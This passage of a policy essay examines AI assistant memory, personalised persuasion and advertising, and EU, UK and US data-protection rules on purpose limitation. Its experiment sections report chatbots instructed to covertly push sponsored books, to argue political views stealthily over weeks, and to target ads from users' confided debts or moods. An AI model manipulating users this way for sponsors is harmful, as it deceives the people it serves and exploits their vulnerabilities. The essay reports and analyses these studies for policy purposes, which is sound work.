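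It is also unclear what counts as a personal matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance Personality vs. Personalization* (2025) quotes one of Meta's examples of a helpful memory, in which a user mentions being vegan and later gets suitable recipes. A diet might be a personal matter, and so might a pupil's trouble with fractions. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a single answer may count as one, so a cautious company may well switch off memory for minors.

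A purpose limit would handle the allergy better. It would allow the warning, because the child mentioned the allergy so that the chatbot would take it into account. The twelve-hour rule also permits some uses that a purpose limit might stop. If a girl says she hates her skin, the memory clause doesn't stop the chatbot from using that to recommend an expensive cream an hour later in the same session.

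New York could add an exception for warnings about physical danger, which would solve the peanut problem. It would not cover the vegan recipes, or a tutor that remembers a pupil's dyslexia. A broader exception for anything that helps the child with her request would cover both, but a court would again have to decide what she had shared the information for.

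## Does knowing the user make persuasion and targeting more effective?

New York's twelve-hour rule is based partly on the idea that a chatbot has more influence over people it remembers. If that is wrong, one argument for restricting memory is weaker, though others remain.

Memory could help a lender sell Ana a loan through persuasion or targeting. The assistant could use it to persuade her with tailored arguments, for example by telling her that she would sleep better with a single monthly payment. The company could use it for targeting, by deciding whether and when to show her the loan. Large experiments on tailored arguments, mostly about politics, have usually found that personal details add little. The evidence on targeting is older and comes mainly from websites and social media.

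### Political arguments with and without personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, and the opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

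GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the six facts. People who debated it then had 81 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated a human without the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 had a 22 percent advantage over humans, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

Measuring what the facts contributed requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them, rather than to human debaters. The original paper reported a significant difference, but in September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) because they had made a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49 percent, with a margin of error from a 3 percent reduction to a 128 percent increase. The experiment was too small to tell whether personal details helped a great deal or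 not at all.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Without personal information, the models shifted people's agreement by an average of 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Personal information added 0.43 points, and no method of using it added more than one point.

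| | GPT-4 debates | British political chats |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| Information about the person | Six demographic facts | The person's opinion and reasons for it, in some versions with nine demographic and political facts |
| Average length | About 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| What participants did | Argued for a side the researchers chose | Discussed their own opinion |
| Gain from personal information | 49% higher odds of moving closer to the opponent | 0.43 points out of 100 |
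| Margin of error | −3% to +128% | 0.22 to 0.64 points |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The 81 percent figure comes from comparing a model with people, and the 0.43 points come from comparing models with and without personal information. The smaller study's corrected results can't rule out a very small effect, so they no longer contradict the larger study.

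The format of the conversations may help explain the difference in the estimates. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument for the person may have counted for more. The models in the larger study had room to present many facts, which turned out to be what persuaded people. The length of the conversations doesn't explain the difference, since it was almost the same in both studies. Nor does the amount of information, because the larger study gave the models people's own reasons for their views, which should be more useful in an argument than their age or ethnicity.

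Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal information. Adding software that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. Both methods would work on a stranger, so a purpose limit on memory would not affect them. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and later ones may make better use of personal details.

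### Tailoring to a person's background or personality

Political tailoring has also had weak results in experiments with written messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to people's personal attributes, even when it used more attributes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts warned against treating their result as final, since better models or methods might succeed.

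Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a flood-defence budget for an invented city. An assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation, making the same points to everyone. For some participants, it explained those points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. It was most persuasive when it used neither these analogies nor a warm tone. In every version, most of the people who had first approved the budget changed their minds, so the arguments were persuasive even without analogies or warmth.

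This tailoring was crude. An assistant that tells users it is explaining flood barriers in terms of their hobby may just irritate them. A remark about Ana's sleep would be subtler and would concern something she cared about.

Psychological traits may be more useful than demographics. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit traits such as personality and political orientation. Across seven small studies, matched messages could influence people's attitudes and intentions, including in consumer marketing. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports more mixed results. When AI-written ads were aimed at people high in openness to new experience, those people's average purchase intention was 4.14, compared with 3.69 among people the ads did not match. Ads aimed at neuroticism, a tendency to worry, did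 no better with the people they were meant for. This is some evidence against the fear that a company can sell to anxious people just by identifying them.

The comparison also matters here, because it is easier to beat a badly matched ad than a good generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), on charity appeals, reports that messages tailored to the wrong type of person consistently raised less money than generic messages. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies. An assistant with wrong memories of its user might therefore sell her less than one with no memories, and some of the memories in the donated ChatGPT files had little basis in what users had said.

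### Experiments with memory

Almost all these studies gave the model a short profile. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory itself. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and neither for a third.

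Over the week, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, at much the same rate in all three groups. The researchers then offered participants the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item and led them to believe that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Participants whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the others did, but no more of the impossible ones. The difference for plausible suggestions was 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's results typically vary), which most researchers would call small.

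The number of personal details people revealed also rose faster over the week in the memory group. If this result holds up, memory could lead users to tell the assistant more, which would give it more to remember. But both differences come from exploratory tests, which are more likely to produce chance results, and the chatbot wasn't trying to sell anything. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells an assistant with memory, though they registered their main tests in advance.

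Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a longer study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

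The experiment doesn't show what memory adds, because people in every group who already used an AI were asked to bring a summary of their preferences from it. It does show that an assistant needs a topic to come up before it can persuade users about it. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters about the economy to encourage it.

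Memory could provide such openings. An assistant that remembered Ana's debts could bring up a loan while helping her plan a weekend away. But the company would risk her noticing. Although the assistant in Velez and colleagues' study had restrained instructions, people in the covert group still rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Other researchers have tested AI sales techniques on simulated customers. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that models persuaded simulated clients significantly better when they had the client's full profile, as scored by another model. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory for insurance sales that records which kinds of argument have worked on each simulated customer and how the customer negotiates. Such a system might record that Ana gives way when someone mentions sleep. That record would be more useful to a lender than a list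 of her preferences, but tests on simulated customers can't establish how well it would work on her.

### Sponsored products inside an answer

The most striking commercial results don't involve memory. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and others asked a chatbot for recommendations.

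| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

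The accuracy column counts people who noticed no bias as zero. When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, only 22 percent of people reported any bias. Adding labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

Choosing a free book differs from spending money, so the researchers also offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had picked. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot had changed which book people chose without making them value it less. Among participants the chatbot had tried to persuade, about 5 percentage points fewer kept their book when they learned which books were sponsored.

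The chatbot worked from the current conversation. It often told readers that a sponsored book suited tastes they had just described, and people were more likely to choose sponsored books in conversations where it did this more. But their choices were more strongly associated with how much it gave the other books faint praise or added caveats about them. A lender could have an assistant do the same with rival loans even if the assistant had never talked with Ana before, so a limit on memory would not prevent it.

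*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to advertising based on memory. The chatbot inferred each person's interests, demographics and personality from previous chats, and worked suitable products into its answers. In the study of 179 people, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Even with a disclosure, about half noticed no advertising. But the study had no group with untargeted ads, so it can't show whether the profiles made the ads more effective.

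Clearer warnings may help people resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less easily persuaded after reading a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and an explanation of how it would try. A "Sponsored" label shows that someone has paid, but not that the assistant is arguing on the sponsor's behalf.

OpenAI puts ads below ChatGPT's answers and says they don't influence the answers, so these experiments don't reflect how ChatGPT works today. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) identifies no major service that publicly describes auctioning places inside the generated text. In the book experiment, the chatbot closest to ChatGPT's current setup put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and it didn't outperform the search page by a statistically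 reliable margin. There is much stronger evidence that ads inside answers can change what people buy than that memory makes ads more persuasive.

### Targeting on websites and social media

Most evidence on targeting predates AI assistants. The best-known study of psychological targeting is by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), who ran Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people had liked to identify groups probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experience, and wrote different ads for each. Ads that matched the group's personality drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than ads that didn't.

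Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. Facebook's software looks for the people in a chosen group who are most likely to respond to each ad. The extraverts who saw one ad may therefore have differed from the extraverts who saw the other, and the wording might not explain the gap in sales. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three of their campaigns. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that matching has no effect, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. OpenAI could avoid the problem by choosing at random which users' memories its ad software may use.

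Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, found that after European countries restricted online tracking, banner ads there became about 65 percent less effective at raising people's stated intent to buy. The loss was larger on general sites, such as news pages, than on specialised ones, such as travel sites, where the page's subject already shows what a visitor wants. A chat about budgeting also shows what the user wants, so memory has less to add.

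Using experiments that Meta ran, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2022) estimated that the typical advertiser on Meta's platforms would pay 37 percent more to win a customer, about $60 instead of $44, without data from outside those platforms. These estimates don't apply directly to assistants, but they suggest that stored data help advertisers more in deciding whom to approach than what to say.

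### What one percentage point is worth

Small effects matter when a company has hundreds of millions of users. According to an estimate cited in the book study, about 23 percent of American consumers made a purchase with the help of AI in December 2025. With roughly 270 million adults in the country, that is about 62 million people. Suppose each made one such purchase a month, and stored information led one more in every hundred to buy a sponsored product:

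62 million × 0.01 = 620,000 extra sales a month

At $50 each, sponsors would gain about $31 million a month, or $370 million a year. For loans, the numbers would be smaller but the harm greater. A shift of one percentage point among a million people in debt would affect 10,000 loans. If each loan cost $300 more than the best alternative, borrowers would lose a total of $3 million, and hardly any could show that the assistant had changed their mind.

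Whether memory could add a whole percentage point depends on the kind of advertising. In the British political experiments, personal information made the models about a twentieth more persuasive. The same proportional effect in the book experiment would add 1.7 points to the 34-point gap between the neutral and the persuasive chatbot. One point is far too much to expect from ordinary ads. In one of Matz and colleagues' Facebook campaigns, about 3.1 million people saw the ads and 390 bought something, or roughly one in 8,000. Adding a point to that rate would multiply sales by about eighty.

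Academic researchers would struggle to detect such a change. The book experiment had about 400 people in each group, enough to reliably detect differences of about ten points. Detecting a difference of about one point takes about a hundred times as many people, or 40,000 per group, which OpenAI could recruit in an afternoon.

### What the experiments leave out

The longest test of memory described here lasted five days, while Ana may use her assistant for years. The researchers chose the topics, and the participants knew they were in a study. Some effects of memory may depend on users having spent months telling a chatbot things they have told nobody else, which these participants had not done.

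Timing is another gap in the research. A lender would care less about Ana's personality than about which week she is exhausted, newly separated and behind with the rent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a related case, a chatbot that adapts its persuasion to bodily signals without telling the person. But an ethics board would probably not let academics offer expensive loans to people in distress, so published studies tend to use e-books and fictional flood barriers instead.

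Averages can also hide harm to the people at greatest risk. If a pitch based on memory had no effect on 99 people but led the hundredth to take a ruinous loan, a typical experiment would find almost no average effect. The companies could look for such cases in their own records.

### Whether an advertisement has to work to be wrong

If OpenAI uses Ana's separation to choose a loan ad for her and she scrolls past it, she loses no money and the lender gains nothing. She may still feel betrayed, as a patient might if her doctor passed her notes to a lender who never called. Under Nissenbaum's test, a failed ad can be as wrong as a successful one, because the company used the information in the same way.

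People who judge a practice by its results will find this unconvincing. They can say that an ad Ana ignores is at worst an annoyance and helps pay for her free assistant. But participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues judged hidden ads by more than the quality of the answers. They rated the answers highly, but called the practice manipulative and intrusive once they knew about it.

Effective persuasion is not always morally wrong. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Few people would want the law to stop Ana's assistant from remembering her debts and persuading her to call a free debt adviser, even though it would be using the same information as the lender's pitch, and perhaps the same arguments about sleep.

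## When the law treats advertising as a compatible use

A company could use the same facts about Ana to tell her about a free debt adviser or to sell her a loan, but European law may treat the two uses differently. The GDPR lets a company use personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the one it specified when it collected the data. The regulation doesn't define "compatible", so regulators and courts have had to work out how much a new purpose can differ from the original one.

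### How regulators interpreted the rule

The fullest guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The Working Party was a committee of the EU's national data protection authorities. It wrote the opinion under the GDPR's predecessor, a directive with the same purpose rule. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but EU legislators put most of its list of factors into the GDPR.

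The Working Party preferred to judge a new use by what a reasonable person in the customer's position would expect, given the whole situation. It rejected comparing the use only with the wording of the company's privacy notice, because that would encourage companies to write ever more legalistic notices that leave room for later uses.

One of its examples is a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. The shop can obviously use a customer's address for each delivery. It can't assume that it may also email the customer personalised offers for organic dairy products, or give the customer's details to a nearby organic butcher. One of these uses may be compatible and the other not, since only the second shares data with an outsider. If the shop secretly gives bigger discounts to customers with Windows computers than to those with Apple ones, that use of their data is very likely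 incompatible.

The lender's ad is most like the dairy offer, because Ana's data stay with the company she gave them to. But few people would be surprised that a grocer advertises cheese to them, whereas Ana didn't go to OpenAI for a loan.

### The five factors and the Digi case

Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires a company to consider at least five things before it uses data for a new purpose:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
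- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they belong to a special category
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The company doesn't have to apply this test if the person consents to the new purpose or if certain kinds of law authorise it. The regulation doesn't set weights for the factors. The Working Party thought that strength on one could make up for weakness on another, so good safeguards might make a use compatible even if its link to the original purpose is fairly loose.

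The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the factors in October 2022 in *Digi* (C-77/21). After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It forgot to delete the copy, and in 2019 an ethical hacker accessed it and told the company.

The Court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of providing the service customers had paid for. It required a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and the new use could not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Digi could reasonably argue that customers expect their provider to repair faults. But it still broke a separate rule if it kept the copy longer than it needed for the repairs.

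*Digi* also made clear that compatibility is at issue only when the new purpose differs from the original one. This matters a great deal for companies that state many purposes at the start.

### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis

Lawyers disagree about whether a use that passes the test also needs its own legal basis. The Working Party's view was that a company needed both a compatible purpose and a legal basis for the new use. But under recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection" is required for a compatible use. Some German commentators call this sentence a drafting error, and *Digi* did not settle the dispute.

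Suppose OpenAI collected Ana's budget conversation to answer her, relying on its contract with her, and training a model were a compatible use. If the contract also covered the training, OpenAI would not have to show that its interest in training outweighed her rights. She would also lose the general right to object, which the GDPR gives people when a company relies on legitimate interests but not when it relies on a contract. In its Europe policy, however, OpenAI names legitimate interests as its basis for training and lets users opt out, so it doesn't depend on the contract covering training.

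### Ana's reminder, the loan and the model

Suppose OpenAI had promised to use Ana's conversations only to help with her requests, and then wanted to use them for something else. The factors would apply to three possible uses as follows.

| | Reminding her to send the letter | Advertising a consolidation loan | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to helping her | Very close | Same subject, different aim | Close for a better assistant, weak for an ad model |
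| Context | She asked for help with the letter | She confided in a helper, not a seller | She may not expect it |
| Nature of the data | Rent arrears | Debts, perhaps the separation | Everything she typed, including the insomnia |
| Consequences for her | Mostly good | A costly loan, or a feeling of exposure | Small unless the model repeats her words |
| Possible safeguards | A setting to turn reminders off | A label, a request for permission | Removing names, an opt-out |
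| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible without her consent | Depends on the model and the safeguards |

The reminder is easy to justify. It arguably isn't a new purpose, since sending the letter on time is part of what she wanted help with. OpenAI would only need to be careful about details, such as whether the reminder mentions her separation on a screen other people can see.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the loan ad is a compatible use because it relates to Ana's debts, it is labeled, the lender learns nothing about her, and people are used to seeing ads on free services. But the Working Party thought that people expect stricter confidentiality in some relationships. Its examples included lawyers and doctors, but also online diaries and other services that hold very personal information. An assistant resembles these services. The Working Party also counted emotional effects,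 including the distress of losing control over personal information, so showing that Ana scrolled past the ad would not be enough to defend it.

The Working Party was particularly strict about big data. According to a law firm's comments quoted in a summary from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, the Working Party found that companies would almost always need opt-in consent for analysis that directly affects individuals. The opinion itself lists profiling for behavioural advertising as one example. A regulator who followed the opinion would almost certainly reject the loan ad without Ana's permission.

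If the assistant mentioned a free debt adviser while helping with the budget, that would probably count as a compatible use, because the suggestion would be closely linked to her purpose and likely to have good consequences. An ad for a budgeting app would be harder to classify. The app would serve her purpose and be less dangerous than a loan, but its maker would still be paying for access to someone who had just confided her debts, so careful regulators could disagree about it.

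Whether training is a compatible use is also a matter of judgement. If OpenAI used her conversation to find out why the assistant miscalculates interest, the case would be close to *Digi*. Training a general model on everything she has written is less like *Digi*, since most of the benefit goes to other people and the model may memorise some of her words. The GDPR's allowance for statistics might help OpenAI, but the Working Party would have required measures to stop anyone from using the results to make decisions about her.

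A model that predicts who will take out a loan would have a much weaker link to her budget. The factors would still miss part of the problem, because they cover consequences for the people whose data the company uses. If the model helped sell a bad loan to someone who had never contributed data, that harm would not obviously count.

### What happens when advertising is on the list

This analysis assumes that OpenAI wants to use the data for a purpose it did not state at the start. If a company lists advertising as a purpose before a user types anything, advertising is an original purpose, so the company doesn't need to apply the compatibility test.

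Ana and a new user could therefore have different protection. Ana had conversations with ChatGPT before OpenAI's European policy mentioned ads, so OpenAI would need her consent or a successful compatibility assessment to use them for advertising. Someone who joined this autumn had notice from the first day. If both typed the same budget, the rule would protect only the copy Ana typed before the policy mentioned ads. The protection also shrinks over time, as users' newer conversations gradually outnumber their old ones.

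The main defence against this tactic is the duty to specify purposes precisely. The Working Party thought that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. A company may group closely related activities under one general purpose, but it shouldn't use that purpose to justify activities only remotely connected to it. If the company's notice is misleading or inconsistent, a regulator has to work out the real purposes from the facts and from what users could reasonably expect, rather than accept the interpretation that suits the company best.

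OpenAI's Europe policy includes a table that sets out each purpose, the types of data OpenAI uses for it and the legal basis. The advertising entries are fairly specific, but the one on personalised ads doesn't mention memories by name. It covers past chats, advertisers' data and "other available information", and that last phrase could mean almost anything OpenAI holds.

The entry on personalisation is much vaguer. The stated purpose is to "personalise and customise your experience across our Services", which is very close to the Working Party's example of a purpose that is too vague. The entry covers data ranging from users' content to their location. The legal basis is partly the contract, as when ChatGPT follows a user's standing instructions, and partly legitimate interests, as when OpenAI suggests topics that might interest her.

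A company could argue that an entry like this covers the assistant's sympathetic case for the loan, as a suggestion that might interest Ana. That argument would probably fail for OpenAI if the lender had paid for the suggestion, because OpenAI lists personalised advertising separately, based on consent. The separate entry would be largely redundant if personalisation already covered paid recommendations. The broad wording would help OpenAI more if nobody had paid.

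The table doesn't list the content of users' chats among the data OpenAI uses to promote its own services. So if OpenAI studied Ana's conversations to work out when she was most likely to upgrade, it would have trouble pointing to a purpose that covered this.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has applied the same duty to AI in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025). This guidance is for those institutions, not companies, but the regulation they follow has nearly the same principles as the one for companies. The guidance calls for a separate purpose at each stage of a system's life. Training a model to write fluent text is one purpose, adjusting it with old recruitment files so that it can screen CVs is another, and using it to help staff with interviews is a third. An institution that wants to reuse training data for something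 else must assess whether the new use is compatible.

The EDPS accepts that a purpose is harder to define while a model is still in development, because developers can't foresee every use. It still expects them to describe the type of model, what it should be able to do and whatever they know about how people will use it. Under this guidance, "building a general-purpose model" would not be a complete statement of purpose, though the technology industry has asked for it to be accepted as one.

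But the duty to be precise doesn't stop a company from using data for a purpose that users dislike, as long as it states that purpose clearly. OpenAI could state specifically that it uses past conversations about money to choose ads from lenders. Ana would then have to rely on other parts of the GDPR, which still require the company to have a valid legal basis. She could also object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including any profiling for it, and the company would have to stop that use, whatever purposes it had listed.

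The company also could not use everything it holds about Ana forever. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a social network may not use all its personal data for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. This ruling could matter more to Ana than the compatibility test because her assistant may hold years of conversations. But the Court did not set a time limit, and a company could argue that a year is reasonable.

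### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Special-category data have stricter protection even if the company listed its purpose correctly. Data can fall into this category even if the person never stated the sensitive fact directly. In a Lithuanian case decided in 2022 (C-184/20), the head of a publicly funded body had to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission was to publish the declaration online, including details about his spouse or partner. The Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the publication involved special-category data.

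Ana told the assistant that she and her husband had separated. By the same reasoning, that sentence reveals something about her sexual orientation, even though separation is not on the GDPR's list and nobody would think her letter to the landlord was about sexuality. Her messages at four in the morning could also become health data if software used them to infer that she has insomnia. Her debts would remain outside the list unless they revealed something on it.

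Memory makes the problem worse because it combines facts. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the Court held in 2023 that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the stricter rule. If a background summary recorded Ana's rent arrears and her poor sleep in the same paragraph, the whole summary might therefore count as health data.

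This partly answers Zarsky and Solove's complaint that companies can get around the categories by inferring what they are not told, because the Court has made the categories wide enough to cover many inferences. But the Court's reasoning, applied fully, would also restrict helpful uses. OpenAI lists contract and legitimate interests as its grounds for ordinary personalisation, but neither lifts the ban on using health data. It would need an exception, such as Ana's explicit consent, even to remember her insomnia when suggesting a quiet hotel room. Almost any long-running memory reveals something about health, religion or sexuality, so a court may eventually try to limit the reasoning.

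### Memory stored on the user's own device

Some assistants keep their memory on a phone or computer instead of a company's servers. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that the EU's rules on cookies cover this kind of memory. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies to storing or reading information on a person's device, whatever the technology. The company needs consent unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested.

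The argument is persuasive, since the directive doesn't mention cookies in that article and a file of past conversations is plainly information. In Ana's case, it would restrict the company more than the purpose rule does. If her phone's assistant stored the date of her letter because she asked for a reminder, the company would not need separate consent. The company would need separate consent to read her debts from the phone to choose a loan ad, even if its privacy policy listed advertising as a purpose.

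However, ChatGPT's memory, as OpenAI describes it, is stored on OpenAI's servers, where the article does not ordinarily apply. Zhang and Zhu warn that companies might respond to the cookie rules by moving memory to the cloud, which is often worse for privacy. They suggest using the Digital Omnibus to clarify that an agent may store what it needs for a service the user has requested.

### California, Maryland and the United Kingdom

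California's privacy regulations give companies less control over which purposes are allowed. A business may collect and use personal information only for purposes the consumer would reasonably expect, unless the consumer consents to others. The business's own disclosures are only one of five factors in determining what the consumer would expect. The others are its relationship with the consumer, the type of information, how it obtained the information, and how obvious it is to the consumer that other companies are involved.

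In an example that resembles *Digi*, the regulation treats fixing errors in a service as strongly linked to a consumer's expectation that the company will use her information to provide that service. But someone who stores photos in the cloud would not expect the company to use them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. OpenAI therefore could not justify the loan ad in California with a line in its policy alone.

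But expectations can change. ChatGPT has shown ads to American users since February, and anyone who opens the free version can see them. In a few years, OpenAI could plausibly argue that everyone expects ads based on their conversations. The context factor in the GDPR has the same weakness. A company may make an unpopular practice seem normal by continuing it long enough, unless regulators ask what people ought to be able to expect.

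Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act instead lets a company collect only the personal data reasonably necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer has requested. A company may collect, use or share sensitive data, including health data, only when strictly necessary for that product or service. The consumer's consent does not lift this limit, so OpenAI could not use information about Ana's insomnia to sell her a mattress in Maryland, even if she agreed.

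Her debts would have much less protection, because they are not on Maryland's list of sensitive data. OpenAI needs them to make the budget, so it may collect them. Whether it may later use them for something else depends on how that use compares with the purposes it disclosed, which is the same problem as in Europe. Maryland also lets people opt out of targeted advertising, but its definition covers ads based on activity across unrelated websites and apps, so it would not include an ad that OpenAI chose from Ana's ChatGPT conversations.

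The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and revised the purpose rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act keeps the five factors and adds a list of purposes that count as compatible without an assessment, such as responding to an emergency, detecting crime or protecting vulnerable people. The list doesn't include advertising. Under the Act, compatibility alone doesn't make a use of data lawful, which settles the argument over recital 50 for the UK.

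A British company that collected data on the basis of consent will usually need fresh consent to use them for something else. OpenAI, however, bases ordinary answers and personalisation on its contract with users and on legitimate interests, so Ana would benefit from this stricter rule only if OpenAI had originally asked for her consent.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would change Article 5(1)(b) for research, archives and statistics, but would not make advertising a compatible use. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, explains that companies and institutions would not have to apply the five factors before reusing data for these three purposes, as long as they had the required safeguards.

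The definition of research would therefore become more important. Under the May draft, research could take place in a company and serve commercial interests, but it also had to be independent and add to society's general knowledge. A published OpenAI study of how people use budgets might meet these conditions, but a private model used to identify likely borrowers probably would not.

The provision on AI is more controversial. The position member states adopted in October would allow companies to train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, with a right to object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text goes far beyond training. It warns that companies could use anything they have collected over the past decades, including old chats, "in the context of AI", and that the companies' interests would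 generally override users' rights.

If noyb is right about the scope, the provision could cover advertising, because the software that matches Ana's conversations with ads may well count as AI. But even if the provision gave OpenAI a legal basis, on the Working Party's view the company would still have to show that using her old budget to sell loans was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the budget. Under the Council's May draft, the person's rights could also override a company's interests, and the provision would not apply where another law explicitly required consent. noyb's objection is stronger if the final text is read as replacing the purpose rule for AI instead of only supplying a legal basis.

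The same draft proposed an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident, but stated that the exception did not cover what people type into the system. Ana's insomnia would therefore have stayed under the existing rule. People routinely volunteer this kind of information to an assistant, so an exception for it would have been very broad.

On cookies, the governments rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their tracking choices once, for example in their browser. They would keep the ePrivacy rules but widen the exceptions to cover uses such as providing a service, measuring audiences and keeping devices secure. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they also kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

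White cites Lokke Moerel, who ten years ago proposed dropping the separate purpose test and now thinks the Commission's amendments on AI training "miss the mark". *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that the package left the regulators unreformed, so they would read the new exemptions as narrowly as the old ones.

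None of these changes is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and it can't begin negotiating a final text with the governments and the Commission until then. A joint draft from two of its committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The AI provision could still change considerably. Until the institutions agree, OpenAI has to justify any new use of Ana's old conversations under the 2016 rules.

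## Whether consent makes the limit optional

OpenAI could avoid the argument about compatible uses by asking Ana for permission. If she agreed, the GDPR would let the company use her old budget to choose a loan ad, even though she typed it for a different reason. The purpose limit therefore protects her only as well as the consent rules do.

Ana's consent would not remove every limit. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, states in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) that a company with consent must still define its purpose, use no more data than that purpose needs and treat people fairly. If Ana agreed to personalised ads, OpenAI could not take that as permission to send information about her debts to a credit bureau.

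### The conditions for valid consent

A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that it was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

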